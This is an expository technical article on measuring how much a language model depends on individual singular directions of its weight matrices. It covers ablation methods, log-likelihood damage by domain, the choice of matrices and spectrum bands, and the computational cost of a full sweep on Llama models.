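# Mapping which singular directions a language model depends on, by ablation and log-likelihood

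## What a fragility map measures

A fragility map is a table that shows how much a language model's predictions worsen when a researcher removes small pieces of its weights one at a time. Each row is one such piece, a singular direction of one of the model's weight matrices, and each column is a domain of text, such as mathematics, code or French. Each cell gives the log-likelihood the model loses on that domain when that direction is removed. No single published study seems to run the whole procedure under this name. Its parts come from work on ablating singular values, locating capabilities inside models and editing weights. Nearly all of that evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of these models have between roughly 100 million and 14 billion parameters.

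### The model and its predictions

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector, one per token, the residual stream.

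Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a relevance score for every earlier one and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately, expanding the vector, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking it again. Most of what the model has learned is in the matrices that do this work. In attention, the query and key matrices together produce the relevance scores, the value matrix extracts the content to move, and the output matrix maps that content back. The MLP in many recent models has an up, a gate and a down matrix. In LLaMa2, the open-weight family that *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examines, the query, key, value, up and gate matrices take their input from the residual stream, and the output and down matrices add to it.

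After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

Suppose the model gave probability p to the token that actually comes next. The log-likelihood of that token is the natural logarithm of p, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 nats and a probability of 0.25 gives −1.39. Averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens of a text and reversing the sign gives the loss that training minimizes, also called the negative log-likelihood. If this loss rises by 0.1 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens has fallen by about a tenth, whatever the loss was before.

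Some studies instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), for instance, measures how much perplexity rises when parts of a matrix are deleted. Either quantity can be computed from the other, but differences in perplexity are hard to compare across domains. A one-point rise in perplexity is a 0.18-nat rise in loss for a text that began at perplexity 5, but only 0.05 nats for a text that began at 20.

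### Singular directions

The rows of the map come from linear algebra. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

The vectors vₖ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors uₖ. The singular values σₖ are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. What a single term does becomes clear when the matrix acts on an input x:

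Wx = Σₖ σₖ (vₖ · x) uₖ

The dot product vₖ · x measures how much of the pattern vₖ the input contains. The matrix multiplies that amount by σₖ and adds the same quantity of uₖ to its output. If x contains 3 units of vₖ and σₖ is 2, the term contributes 6 units of uₖ. In the field's shorthand, vₖ is what the matrix reads, uₖ is what it writes and σₖ is how strongly. A singular direction, as a row of the map, is the whole term: input vector, output vector and strength together. (Papers that multiply row vectors from the left, Cancedda's among them, have the roles of u and v the other way round.)

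A fragility map of LLaMa2 7B has a little over 900,000 possible rows, one for each singular direction. The model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to Cancedda. With seven matrices per layer, that makes 224 matrices of 4,096 directions each.

Rows can also be hard to interpret individually when their singular values are close together. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition, and when they are nearly equal, a slight change to the weights can mix the directions thoroughly. Many matrices have long runs of nearly equal values, and a row from such a run may describe an arbitrary direction within a plane, although the plane itself is well defined.

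We cannot infer how much the model depends on a direction from its singular value σₖ, so we have to measure it. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, explains why with a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits by the same amount does not change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. A direction can therefore have a small singular value, because the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along it, and still separate the two or three tokens in contention.

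Xu took the final vector in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models and replaced its component along the 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values with an average value. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the prediction and the loss several times as much on average. The effect varied widely between documents. The prediction changed more than under random changes in only 47 to 68% of them, and the worst-hit tenth accounted for most of the excess loss. The unembedding is also a special case, because no later layer can repair the damage, but Staats and colleagues found a similar pattern in matrices further inside a Pythia model. When they zeroed each matrix's singular values one tenth at a time, removing the largest tenth did the most harm, but in the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm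 than removing a tenth from the middle.

### Damage and the map

So the effect has to be measured on the predictions. For each domain one needs a probe set, a fixed collection of texts from that domain. The model scores these texts twice, once intact and once with direction k ablated, that is, removed for the length of the measurement. If the probe set for domain d has N tokens, and yₜ is the token that actually stands at position t, then the damage is

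D(k, d) = (1/N) Σₜ [ln p(yₜ) − ln p₋ₖ(yₜ)]

where p is the intact model's probability and p₋ₖ the probability after ablation, both given the preceding text. Positive damage means the model got worse. A negative value means it predicts the text better without the direction, which can happen.

For a single token, this is Xu's formula for the change in loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same idea to a smaller unit, a single weight. It scores the weight by the cross-entropy (average loss) of the model without that weight minus the cross-entropy of the original model.

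Here is a small map. It is fictional, and its numbers serve only to show how to read one.

| Direction (invented) | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning | Factual recall | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: layer 3, down matrix, k = 1 | 0.410 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.470 |
| B: layer 18, output matrix, k = 12 | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| C: layer 22, up matrix, k = 300 | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

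Removing direction A makes the model worse in every column. Its typical probability for the right token drops by about a third in mathematics and code, and by about two fifths in factual recall. Removing direction B does far less harm. It lowers the typical probability in mathematics by about 6%, but this is more than five times the harm in any other column. This contrast between columns is the direction's specificity. Removing direction C has no visible effect, and without an estimate of the noise we can't tell whether the −0.002 under code is a real improvement or chance variation in the texts.

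Each cell is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm is spread across tokens. B's 0.062 could come from a slight loss on every token of mathematics, or from a loss of 6.2 nats on one token in a hundred, perhaps only the digits after an equals sign, and nothing on the rest. The token-by-token values are worth keeping because they distinguish these cases.

Log-likelihood can register damage that benchmark scores miss. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) provides a coarser table of the same shape, made by switching off whole groups of components in two models and recording the drop in benchmark scores. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fall to 0% under nearly every ablation. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, mostly drop by less than 6% and in one case rise by 4.1%.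 This pattern is informative, but a score of zero cannot fall further, so two ablations that both reach it look equally bad even if one has done much more harm. Log-likelihood has no such floor. It can also register a loss too small to change any answer, which matters when removing one direction among hundreds of thousands.

### Dependence and storage

A fragility map measures how much a model, as it stands, loses when a given direction is removed. It does not show where a skill is stored, though it is easily misread that way. Studies of brain injuries can be misread in the same way, because a lesion can show that the intact system needed a part but does not by itself show what the part did. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, by Roll, Kries and colleagues, takes its method from those studies. It zeroes out parameters and compares the resulting symptoms with those of aphasia,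 the loss of language after brain damage.

Attention sinks are a good example of how a capability can depend on a direction without being stored there. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and the model learns to put the surplus on the first token of the text. Cancedda found that in LLaMa2 13B an early MLP draws this surplus by writing a very large vector into the first token's residual stream, almost entirely along directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Filtering out these signals raised the loss sharply and often made the generated text repetitive. When they were kept, Cancedda could suppress a quarter of the unembedding's directions after layer 12 and the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. If the loss is in nats, that lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 24%. A fragility map that included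 the directions that write the sink would presumably show heavy damage to both mathematics and French, but this would not be evidence that either is stored there.

Low damage doesn't reliably show that a direction is unused, either. Ablating a direction that normally contributes a good deal may do little damage if another part of the model does the same job, or if later layers make up for the loss, which is called compensation.

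A fragility map describes only the particular set of weights it was measured on. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it steeply. They conclude that small singular values become important through fine-tuning. That may be right, but when the values were removed first, the model could also have adjusted to their removal during fine-tuning, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, a map of the model before fine-tuning would be a poor guide to the model after it. The same caution applies to using a map to choose a lasting edit to the weights, since the map does not describe the edited model.

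### From reading directions to removing them

Much of the interest in singular directions as units of a language model comes from a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. They decomposed weight matrices of GPT-2, projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary and looked at which tokens scored highest. Many of the resulting lists were coherent. In one late attention head, a direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. They also removed individual directions by subtracting the term σₖuₖvₖᵀ from the weights. On a prompt that called for "fire", removing the fire direction lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions from the same head did. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, which they attributed to the model doing the same processing in many places at once.

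Later studies replaced the word lists with measurements over more text. Cancedda filtered bands of directions out of the residual stream and tracked the loss on 405 English prompts, with a second run on code. Staats and colleagues deleted tenths of the spectrum from every matrix of a given type. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied individual directions in GPT-2 Small. They attached an adjustable mask to each direction and trained the masks to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's output. On a task that asks who received an object in a short sentence, the reduced model kept about 9% of the directions and matched the original's answer 77% of the time. The match was only 33% on a number-comparison task, so the sparse description fits some behaviours much better than others. Ahmad and colleagues caution that they treat matrices separately and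 have not established each direction's causal role.

These experiments provide only part of a fragility map. Some remove directions in large groups, others use a few narrow tasks, and several measure the loss on general text. A full map needs a row for each singular direction and columns for a range of domains.

### Other meanings of "fragility"

The word already has other technical uses in the same literature, and two of them are close enough to cause confusion.

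*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures fragility with classifiers. The experimenter trains a simple classifier to recover some property, such as whether a sentence is morally loaded, from a model's internal activations. The experimenter then adds random noise to the activations in steps, from 0.1 to 10, until the classifier's accuracy falls below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. A layer counts as fragile if its classifier fails at low noise. This measure showed a difference that accuracy did not. After fine-tuning on three different collections of text, peak accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 for all of them, but the average noise needed to break the classifier was 5.63 for repeated moral statements, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 for ordinary prose. The paper writes the noise level as σ, which is unrelated to singular values. More importantly, the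 test doesn't measure the model's next-token predictions, so a property could be fragile in this sense and make no difference to anything the model writes.

The second use concerns individual parameters. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the sources of a model's fragility with a measure called first-order local influence (FI). Roughly, FI compares how much a very small change to a parameter shifts the model's confidence in its own answer with how much it shifts the whole output distribution. Because the change is infinitesimal, FI can be computed from gradients without removing anything. Dai and colleagues also tested the scores by setting parameters to zero. Zeroing the 1% with the highest FI took Qwen2 below chance on multiple-choice geography questions, while zeroing a random 5% left it nearly unchanged. The separation was less clear for generated text.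 With 8% of Llama2-13B's parameters zeroed, overlap with the original output was 0.40 when the parameters were chosen for high FI and 0.43 when they were chosen at random.

FI and damage both measure how much a model depends on parts of its weights. FI scores individual parameters, each a single entry of a matrix, whereas damage is measured by subtracting a singular direction, which usually changes every entry a little. FI also relies on gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change and may poorly predict the effect of removing the whole term.

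## Choosing the matrices and singular directions to test

Before measuring any damage, a researcher must decide which of the model's matrices to decompose, whether to decompose them singly or in combination, and which of the resulting directions to remove. Each decision changes which directions the map includes. Two maps of the same model can therefore differ because their makers decomposed the weights differently, even if every measurement in both is correct.

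### Which matrices

The seven matrices in a Llama layer affect the predictions in different ways. The effect is simplest for the output and down matrices, where removing a direction stops the layer from adding the vector u to the residual stream when the matrix's input contains v. The effect is almost as simple for the value matrix, which determines the content that attention moves, because the output matrix passes on any change in that content linearly. The query and key matrices affect the relevance scores. Each head distributes a fixed total of attention, so removing a direction that raised one token's score also increases the attention to all the others.

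In the MLP, each entry of the expanded vector is an output of the up matrix multiplied by a gate value, which is an output of the gate matrix passed through a nonlinear function. Removing a direction from the up matrix makes little difference to entries whose gate value is near zero. Removing one from the gate matrix changes which entries are near zero, so its effect can vary a good deal from text to text.

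None of the seven matrix types can safely be left out. Staats and colleagues deleted tenths of the spectrum from one matrix type at a time in a fine-tuned BERT, and the tenth with the largest singular values mattered most in all six types. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the strongest directions from four newer models and found that attention and the MLP both contributed to the resulting loss of accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

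If there is only enough computing time to test some of the layers, the rule for choosing them should be set before any results are seen. Shihab and colleagues chose theirs from the weights alone, before running any benchmark. Their rule picked layers 16 to 24 in Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing in advance kept the results from influencing the selection, but the rule favoured layers whose strength is concentrated in a few directions, so the findings may not carry over to other layers.

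### What to decompose

The easiest option is to decompose each matrix as the model file stores it. Each row of the map then corresponds to subtracting one term from one matrix. In attention, though, a stored query matrix stacks the query projections of all the heads (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). A single direction's output vector usually has nonzero entries in many heads, so removing the direction slightly changes the queries in all of them. Decomposing each head's slice separately avoids this.

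Slicing doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that a head never uses its query matrix or its key matrix alone. Leaving aside a scaling constant and the tokens' positions, the relevance score between tokens i and j is the dot product of the query W_Q xᵢ and the key W_K xⱼ:

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

Only the product W_QᵀW_K affects the attention score. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by the inverse transpose of M, leaves this product unchanged. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different singular directions in their query matrices. The same is true of the value and output matrices, because only their product W_O W_V affects the head's output.

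Writing out the decompositions shows why the directions of the product need not match those of its factors. If W_Q = U_Q Σ_Q V_Qᵀ and W_K = U_K Σ_K V_Kᵀ, then

W_Qᵀ W_K = V_Q (Σ_Q U_Qᵀ U_K Σ_K) V_Kᵀ

The product inherits the factors' input vectors only if the bracket is diagonal, apart from reordering. In general, that requires the output vectors of the two matrices to line up one to one, which training does not guarantee. Even when they line up, the order of importance can change. If the query matrix has strengths of 10 and 1 along two shared axes, and the key matrix has strengths of 0.1 and 5, the product has strengths of 1 and 5. The query matrix's strongest direction is then the weaker of the two in the product.

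Shihab and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to delete the strongest directions of query-key products. Changing the two factors separately, by ΔQ and ΔK, changes the product by ΔQᵀW_K + W_QᵀΔK + ΔQᵀΔK, which need not resemble the product's top terms. They therefore also searched for the pair of changes that came closest to the intended deletion under the same limits on rank and total size. On text not used in the search, more of the resulting change lay in the intended subspace. They point out that this measures only orientation, because a tiny change can point in exactly the right direction while deleting almost nothing, so they also measured the remaining error.

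Query-key products are harder to use in most recent open models because these models have rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The query-key matrix becomes W_QᵀRW_K, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so each distance has its own set of singular directions. In one edit, Shihab and colleagues replaced these matrices with their average over many token pairs. To run the model with this average, they had to bypass the rotation in the affected head, so they describe the result as a surrogate for normal attention. GPT-2 doesn't have this difficulty because it adds position information to the token vectors at the start.

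Value-output products don't have this problem either, since the rotation applies only to queries and keys. A researcher can also remove a single term of a value-output product exactly, by multiplying the head's slice of the output matrix by I − uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and u is the direction the term writes along. This deletes what the head writes along u but leaves the value matrix unchanged, which is useful in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of four heads share one set of values.

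Some models also add a fixed vector b, called a bias, after multiplying by a matrix, so the full operation is Wx + b. Decomposing W alone ignores b. Ahmad and colleagues fold the bias into the matrix by putting a constant 1 at the front of the input and adding b to the matrix as an extra column (an extra row in their notation). They do this for each head's query-key and value-output products in GPT-2 Small, and for its two MLP matrices. They have to decompose the MLP matrices separately because there is a nonlinear function between them. The folded query-key matrix captures a head's tendency to attend to certain tokens whatever the query, which the plain product omits.

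Folding the bias into the matrix, however, requires an arbitrary choice of constant. A constant of 10 with a bias column of b/10 would produce the same output, but from a different matrix with different singular directions. This choice matters for GPT-2 but not for Llama, whose matrices have no biases.

Almost every model normalizes the residual stream before most matrices act on it, dividing the vector by its overall size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. Those weights behave like part of the next matrix, and Xu multiplied them into the unembedding before decomposing it. It makes sense to do the same for the query, key, value, gate and up matrices, which also come after learned weights. Xu also subtracted the average over the vocabulary, a step specific to the unembedding. Without it, a direction that raises every logit equally could have a large singular value and no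 effect on the prediction.

All these decompositions treat every input direction alike, although real inputs vary much more along some directions than others. A direction's typical contribution is σₖ times the typical size of vₖ · x, so a weak direction can contribute a lot if the inputs have large components along vₖ. Activation weighting accounts for this. The experimenter averages xxᵀ over the tokens of a calibration text to get a matrix C, finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = C, and decomposes WS instead of W. Each singular value then equals the root-mean-square size of that term's contribution on the calibration text. Compression methods often use a version of this, because dropping the smallest terms then changes the output least on average.

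The drawback for a fragility map is that its rows now depend on the choice of calibration text. If that text is mostly English prose, directions that matter only for code or Chinese will have small singular values, and an experimenter who tests the strongest directions will miss them. Using the same number of calibration tokens from every domain reduces this bias, but adding a domain still changes the rows.

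A reasonable default for a Llama-type model is therefore to test each head's value-output product, each head's slices of the query and key matrices, and each of the three MLP matrices separately. This default folds in the learned normalization weights and omits activation weighting. The query and key results should be interpreted most cautiously, because they describe the individual factors rather than the query-key product that determines attention.

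### Which part of the spectrum

The largest singular values are the natural place to start, because they account for most of a matrix's effect on an input chosen at random. But a trained model's inputs are not random, and the best evidence that small singular values matter too comes from Staats and colleagues. They compared weight matrices with what random matrix theory predicts for a matrix that has learned nothing. If a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, then nearly all its singular values fall between

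s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

and follow a known curve, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. Untrained weights fit this curve closely, so singular values outside the range suggest that training has changed those directions. If one side of a matrix is four times as long as the other, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so it can have unusually large singular values but none that fall below the range.

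Staats and colleagues applied this test to BERT-base, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. To see whether the outlying directions were related to real text, they compared each input vector vₖ with the main axes along which the layer's actual inputs vary. In the up matrix of one BERT layer, the best match exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values. A perfect match would score 1, and chance alone would give a little over 0.1. The match was much weaker in the middle of the spectrum, where the singular values looked random.

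The pattern differed between matrices. In the layer examined most closely in Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices all had large outliers that matched the inputs. Pythia's up and down matrices also had small outliers. In Llama, these appeared in the gate and up matrices but hardly at all in the down matrix. The output matrices looked almost random in that layer, but the largest directions of Pythia's output matrix matched the inputs in a later layer. In Pythia's down matrix, the large directions began to match the inputs within the first thousand updates, while the small ones came to match them only late in pretraining.

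Ablation supports this reading. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues report that zeroing the singular values outside the random range raised perplexity far more than zeroing values from the bulk inside it. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values could be the third most influential tenth. These results don't show which individual directions in the smallest tenth were responsible, because Staats and colleagues removed singular values in groups. In the BERT experiments, they did so because removing just one had a negligible effect.

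In BERT, the key matrices' directions with the smallest singular values deviated from the random prediction. Deleting them did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but it did hurt performance on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A map with only a BoolQ column would therefore not have shown that performance on WiC depends on these directions.

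The random-looking bulk can matter as well. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then deleted singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The normally trained network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50%, while the partly frozen network's fell from 46% to chance, because its later layers had learned to use the details of the untrained random matrices. Random matrix theory can therefore suggest which directions training changed, but it can't show which ones could be removed without harming the finished model.

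Xu divided the unembedding's singular directions into twenty equal bands across the whole spectrum and measured how much the prediction changed for a given change in the logits. Most bands differed from random directions by no more than about a factor of two. The ratio rose steeply in the last few bands and was highest in the last one in all ten models.

The algebra explains how this can happen. A small change ε along direction k moves the logits by εσₖuₖ, where uₖ is a pattern over the vocabulary. The prediction changes by about half the variance of these movements, with each token weighted by its probability p. Dividing by the squared length of the logit change gives

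½ ε²σₖ² Varₚ(uₖ) / (ε²σₖ²) = ½ Varₚ(uₖ)

and the singular value cancels out. What remains is how much the plausible tokens differ along that pattern. A high ratio is not the same as high total damage, since the last band also moves the logits least. But the ranking has practical consequences. When Xu truncated the unembedding by dropping the directions with the smallest singular values, the loss rose more than when random directions were dropped. Choosing them by their effect on the prediction did less harm than choosing at random.

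A partial sweep should take directions from the top, middle and bottom of each matrix's spectrum. Testing only the largest directions would miss real dependence on smaller ones, even though deleting small ones can sometimes improve a model. The largest should still be included, because removing the largest tenth did the most harm in every type of BERT matrix, and Shihab and colleagues found that removing the largest directions did more damage on average than matched random changes.

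### When singular values are nearly equal

A change in the weights mixes two singular directions more easily when their singular values are closer together. For a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 1.00 and 0.99, setting both off-diagonal entries to 0.01 rotates the singular vectors by about 32 degrees. With diagonal entries of 1.00 and 0.50, the same change rotates them by only about 1 degree.

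The gaps between neighbouring singular values are small throughout the bulk. An up matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 singular values, and if they were spread evenly over the random range for a matrix of its shape, neighbours would differ by about 0.03% of a typical value. The decomposition of one fixed set of weights still gives definite vectors, and the damage from removing each one is a valid measurement. But after a little more training, the 2,000th singular direction may be a different mixture of the directions near it.

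Mixing can also hide a dependence. Suppose the model depends on a single pattern, removing it lowers the log-likelihood by 0.08 nats, and the damage grows with the square of the amount removed. If the decomposition returns two equally strong directions at 45 degrees to this pattern, ablating either one removes half of the pattern and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.02 nats. The two separate drops total only 0.04 nats. Ablating both directions gives the full 0.08 nat drop, however the vectors are oriented within their plane, so a run of directions with nearly equal singular values should be ablated as a group.

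The boundaries of a group should fall at clear gaps between singular values. The equal bands used in the experiments on BERT, Pythia and the unembedding are convenient but can separate directions with similar values. To check a grouping, one can decompose the same matrix from two late training checkpoints, if the developer has published them. A direction whose vectors have barely moved between checkpoints can have its own row. If the vectors have changed but the space they span has not, they belong in one group.

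### Numerical rank and matrix size

A matrix with m rows and n columns has min(m, n) singular directions, but some of their singular values may be zero, or so close to zero that they only reflect rounding error. The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small threshold. Shihab and colleagues count every singular value that is at least one millionth of the largest.

The difference is greatest for attention products. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head's query-key product is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, but its queries and keys have only 128 numbers each, so at most 128 singular values can be nonzero. Deleting the "smallest tenth" of the 4,096 directions removes 410 directions whose singular values are all zero. This does no damage, and an experimenter could mistake that for evidence that the bottom of the spectrum doesn't matter. Shihab and colleagues delete the top 1% of the numerical rank,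 which is two directions for such a head. Deleting 1% of the matrix size would have removed 41 directions, almost a third of the 128 the head can use.

The random baseline also needs to account for the head's limited rank. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* explains that the product of a random query matrix and a random key matrix has only as many nonzero singular values as the head has dimensions, with a gap between those values and zero. Even an untrained head would look highly structured if it were compared with the prediction for a full 4,096-by-4,096 random matrix.

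Stored matrices usually have nearly full numerical rank. *SMoA* (2026), a fine-tuning paper, argues from this that the small singular values can't be dismissed as noise. Keeping only the r largest terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition gives a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, so many small values can add up to a substantial error. The argument is sound, but its evidence about real transformers comes from Staats and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. A high numerical rank can also overstate how many directions are meaningful, because many model files store weights to only two or three significant digits, and rounding alone can create singular values well above a millionth of the largest.

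Other measures describe how concentrated the singular values are. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Shihab and colleagues use the participation ratio, (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴, which equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the query-key products they analysed, the median ratio ranged from 5.5 to 7.4 across the four models, although such products have around a hundred nonzero singular values. They chose layers with concentrated spectra, so other layers probably have higher ratios. A low value on either measure means only that a few directions hold most of the matrix's strength.

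### The size of a full sweep

The number of rows in a complete map depends on the model's dimensions. According to its published configuration, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP that expands each vector to 14,336 numbers. Each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, each with 128 numbers.

| Matrix | Shape (output × input) | Directions per layer | Directions in 32 layers |
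|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Total | | 22,528 | 720,896 |

That is about a fifth fewer than in LLaMa2 7B, even though LLaMa2 7B is slightly smaller, because the newer model shares its keys and values between heads. The unembedding would add 4,096. Replacing the value and output matrices with one product per head would remove the 32,768 value directions and leave 688,128.

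With five domains, the table's 720,896 directions give about 3.6 million cells. If scoring all five probe sets took 30 seconds per direction, the sweep would take one processor about 250 days. The work can be split across many processors because the ablations don't depend on each other, but most researchers would want to narrow the search first. Dividing each matrix's spectrum into tenths gives only 2,240 groups, which one processor could test in about 19 hours. The experimenter can then subdivide the groups whose ablation does damage, down to single directions where the gaps between singular values allow it. Gradients can help estimate which ones to try first.

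This shortcut can miss directions that matter, because removing some directions in a group may hurt the model while removing others helps it, and the two effects can cancel. Testing a random sample of single directions from the groups that looked harmless gives some idea of how often that happens.

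## Removing a direction and estimating the loss

The exact way to fill in a cell of the map is to remove the direction and score the probe set again. A faster way is to use a gradient to predict the result without removing anything. Llama 3.1 8B has about 720,000 directions. Exact measurement is too slow to use on all of them, and gradient estimates are badly wrong for some, so a practical sweep needs both.

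### Removing one term exactly

Ablating direction k replaces W with W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Two other expressions give the same matrix:

W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ = W(I − vₖvₖᵀ) = (I − uₖuₖᵀ)W

The middle expression deletes the vₖ component of the input before W acts on it. Because vₖ is perpendicular to all the other input vectors, Wvₖ = σₖuₖ, so Wvₖvₖᵀ is the term to remove. The last expression deletes the uₖ component of the output, which removes the same term because uₖᵀW = σₖvₖᵀ. Deleting the component along an arbitrary vector would usually remove parts of several terms.

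The last form is convenient because the experimenter can leave the weights alone and subtract uₖ(uₖ · y) from the matrix's output y. A batch can then hold several copies of one text, each with a different direction removed. If the matrix has a bias, the subtraction has to come before the bias is added, or it will also remove part of the bias.

Rounding can spoil the measurement when the experimenter edits the weights directly. Many model files use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, removing a direction of typical strength changes a typical entry by about 1.6%, and rounding the edited weights back to bfloat16 adds an error about a tenth as large as that change. For a direction ten times weaker, the rounding error is about as large as the change. Running both the intact and ablated models in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this problem.

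### Projecting out of the residual stream

A similar-looking formula describes a much larger intervention. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the residual stream that are active mainly in one language. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each residual vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They then replaced the residual vector x with x − ddᵀx, where d is one of these language-specific directions, scaled to length one. Removing a language's top two directions raised the loss on that language far more than on the others.

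This projection removes everything along d from the residual stream, whichever part of the model wrote it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final residual stream is the sum of 65 vectors: the token's embedding, plus one attention output and one MLP output from each of 32 layers. Suppose a token's vector has 10 units along uₖ, and a single output matrix wrote half a unit of that. Ablating the singular direction in that matrix leaves 9.5 units, while projecting uₖ out of the stream leaves none.

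Deng and colleagues' result therefore shows that the model depends on the direction, but not through which matrix. A row of a fragility map stands for one term of one matrix, so it needs the smaller intervention of removing only that term. If many components write a direction, projecting it out of the stream could do heavy damage even if removing it from any single matrix would do almost none.

### Deletion, scaling and replacement by the mean

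Direction k adds aₖ = σₖ(vₖ · x) units of uₖ to the matrix's output. Deletion sets aₖ to zero, which may be a value the rest of the model has never encountered. Suppose aₖ averages 6 over ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1. The alternatives then disturb the output by very different amounts:

| Ablation | What replaces aₖ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 6² + 1² = 37 |
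| Scaling by half | aₖ/2 | 37/4 = 9.25 |
| Resampling | the value from an unrelated text | 2 |
| Mean replacement | 6 | 1 |

Most of the disturbance from deletion comes from losing the constant 6, which carries no information about the text. Losing it may still disrupt later layers, because training adjusted them to inputs that include it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a whole attention head or MLP, even an irrelevant one, can push the inputs of later, relevant components outside their usual range. In the paper's experiments, preserving performance required keeping more components with zeroing than with mean replacement.

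Mean replacement keeps the constant and removes only the variation. If μ is the average input, the ablated output is

Wx − σₖuₖ(vₖ · (x − μ))

which is the output after deletion plus the fixed vector σₖ(vₖ · μ)uₖ. Xu used this form for the unembedding. It asks the model to do without whatever the direction conveys about a particular text, while its average contribution stays in place.

The result depends on which texts are used to compute the average. If each domain has its own mean, removing a direction that only marks text as French will seem harmless, because the French mean preserves that information. A single mean over equal numbers of tokens from every domain avoids this problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately for each token position. Its related method, optimal ablation, chooses the constant by optimization instead, but does not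 change the first position because the value there is the same for every text. Using a separate mean for each position also preserves an attention sink on the first token, which deletion may destroy.

Resampling gives the model values that occur in real text, but they come from a different text and can skew its predictions. Scaling changes the model less than deletion does and is most useful for testing how damage grows. If removing half of σₖ does half the damage of removing all of it, the damage is roughly linear and a gradient estimate should work well. If removing half does only a quarter of the damage, nearly all the damage comes from curvature, which the gradient misses.

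Deletion is the natural default for the map because damage is defined by removing the term, and a lasting edit would often remove it too. The most damaging rows are worth repeating with mean replacement. If deleting a direction does heavy damage but mean replacement does little, that would suggest the model depends on a constant offset from that direction and makes little use of its variation.

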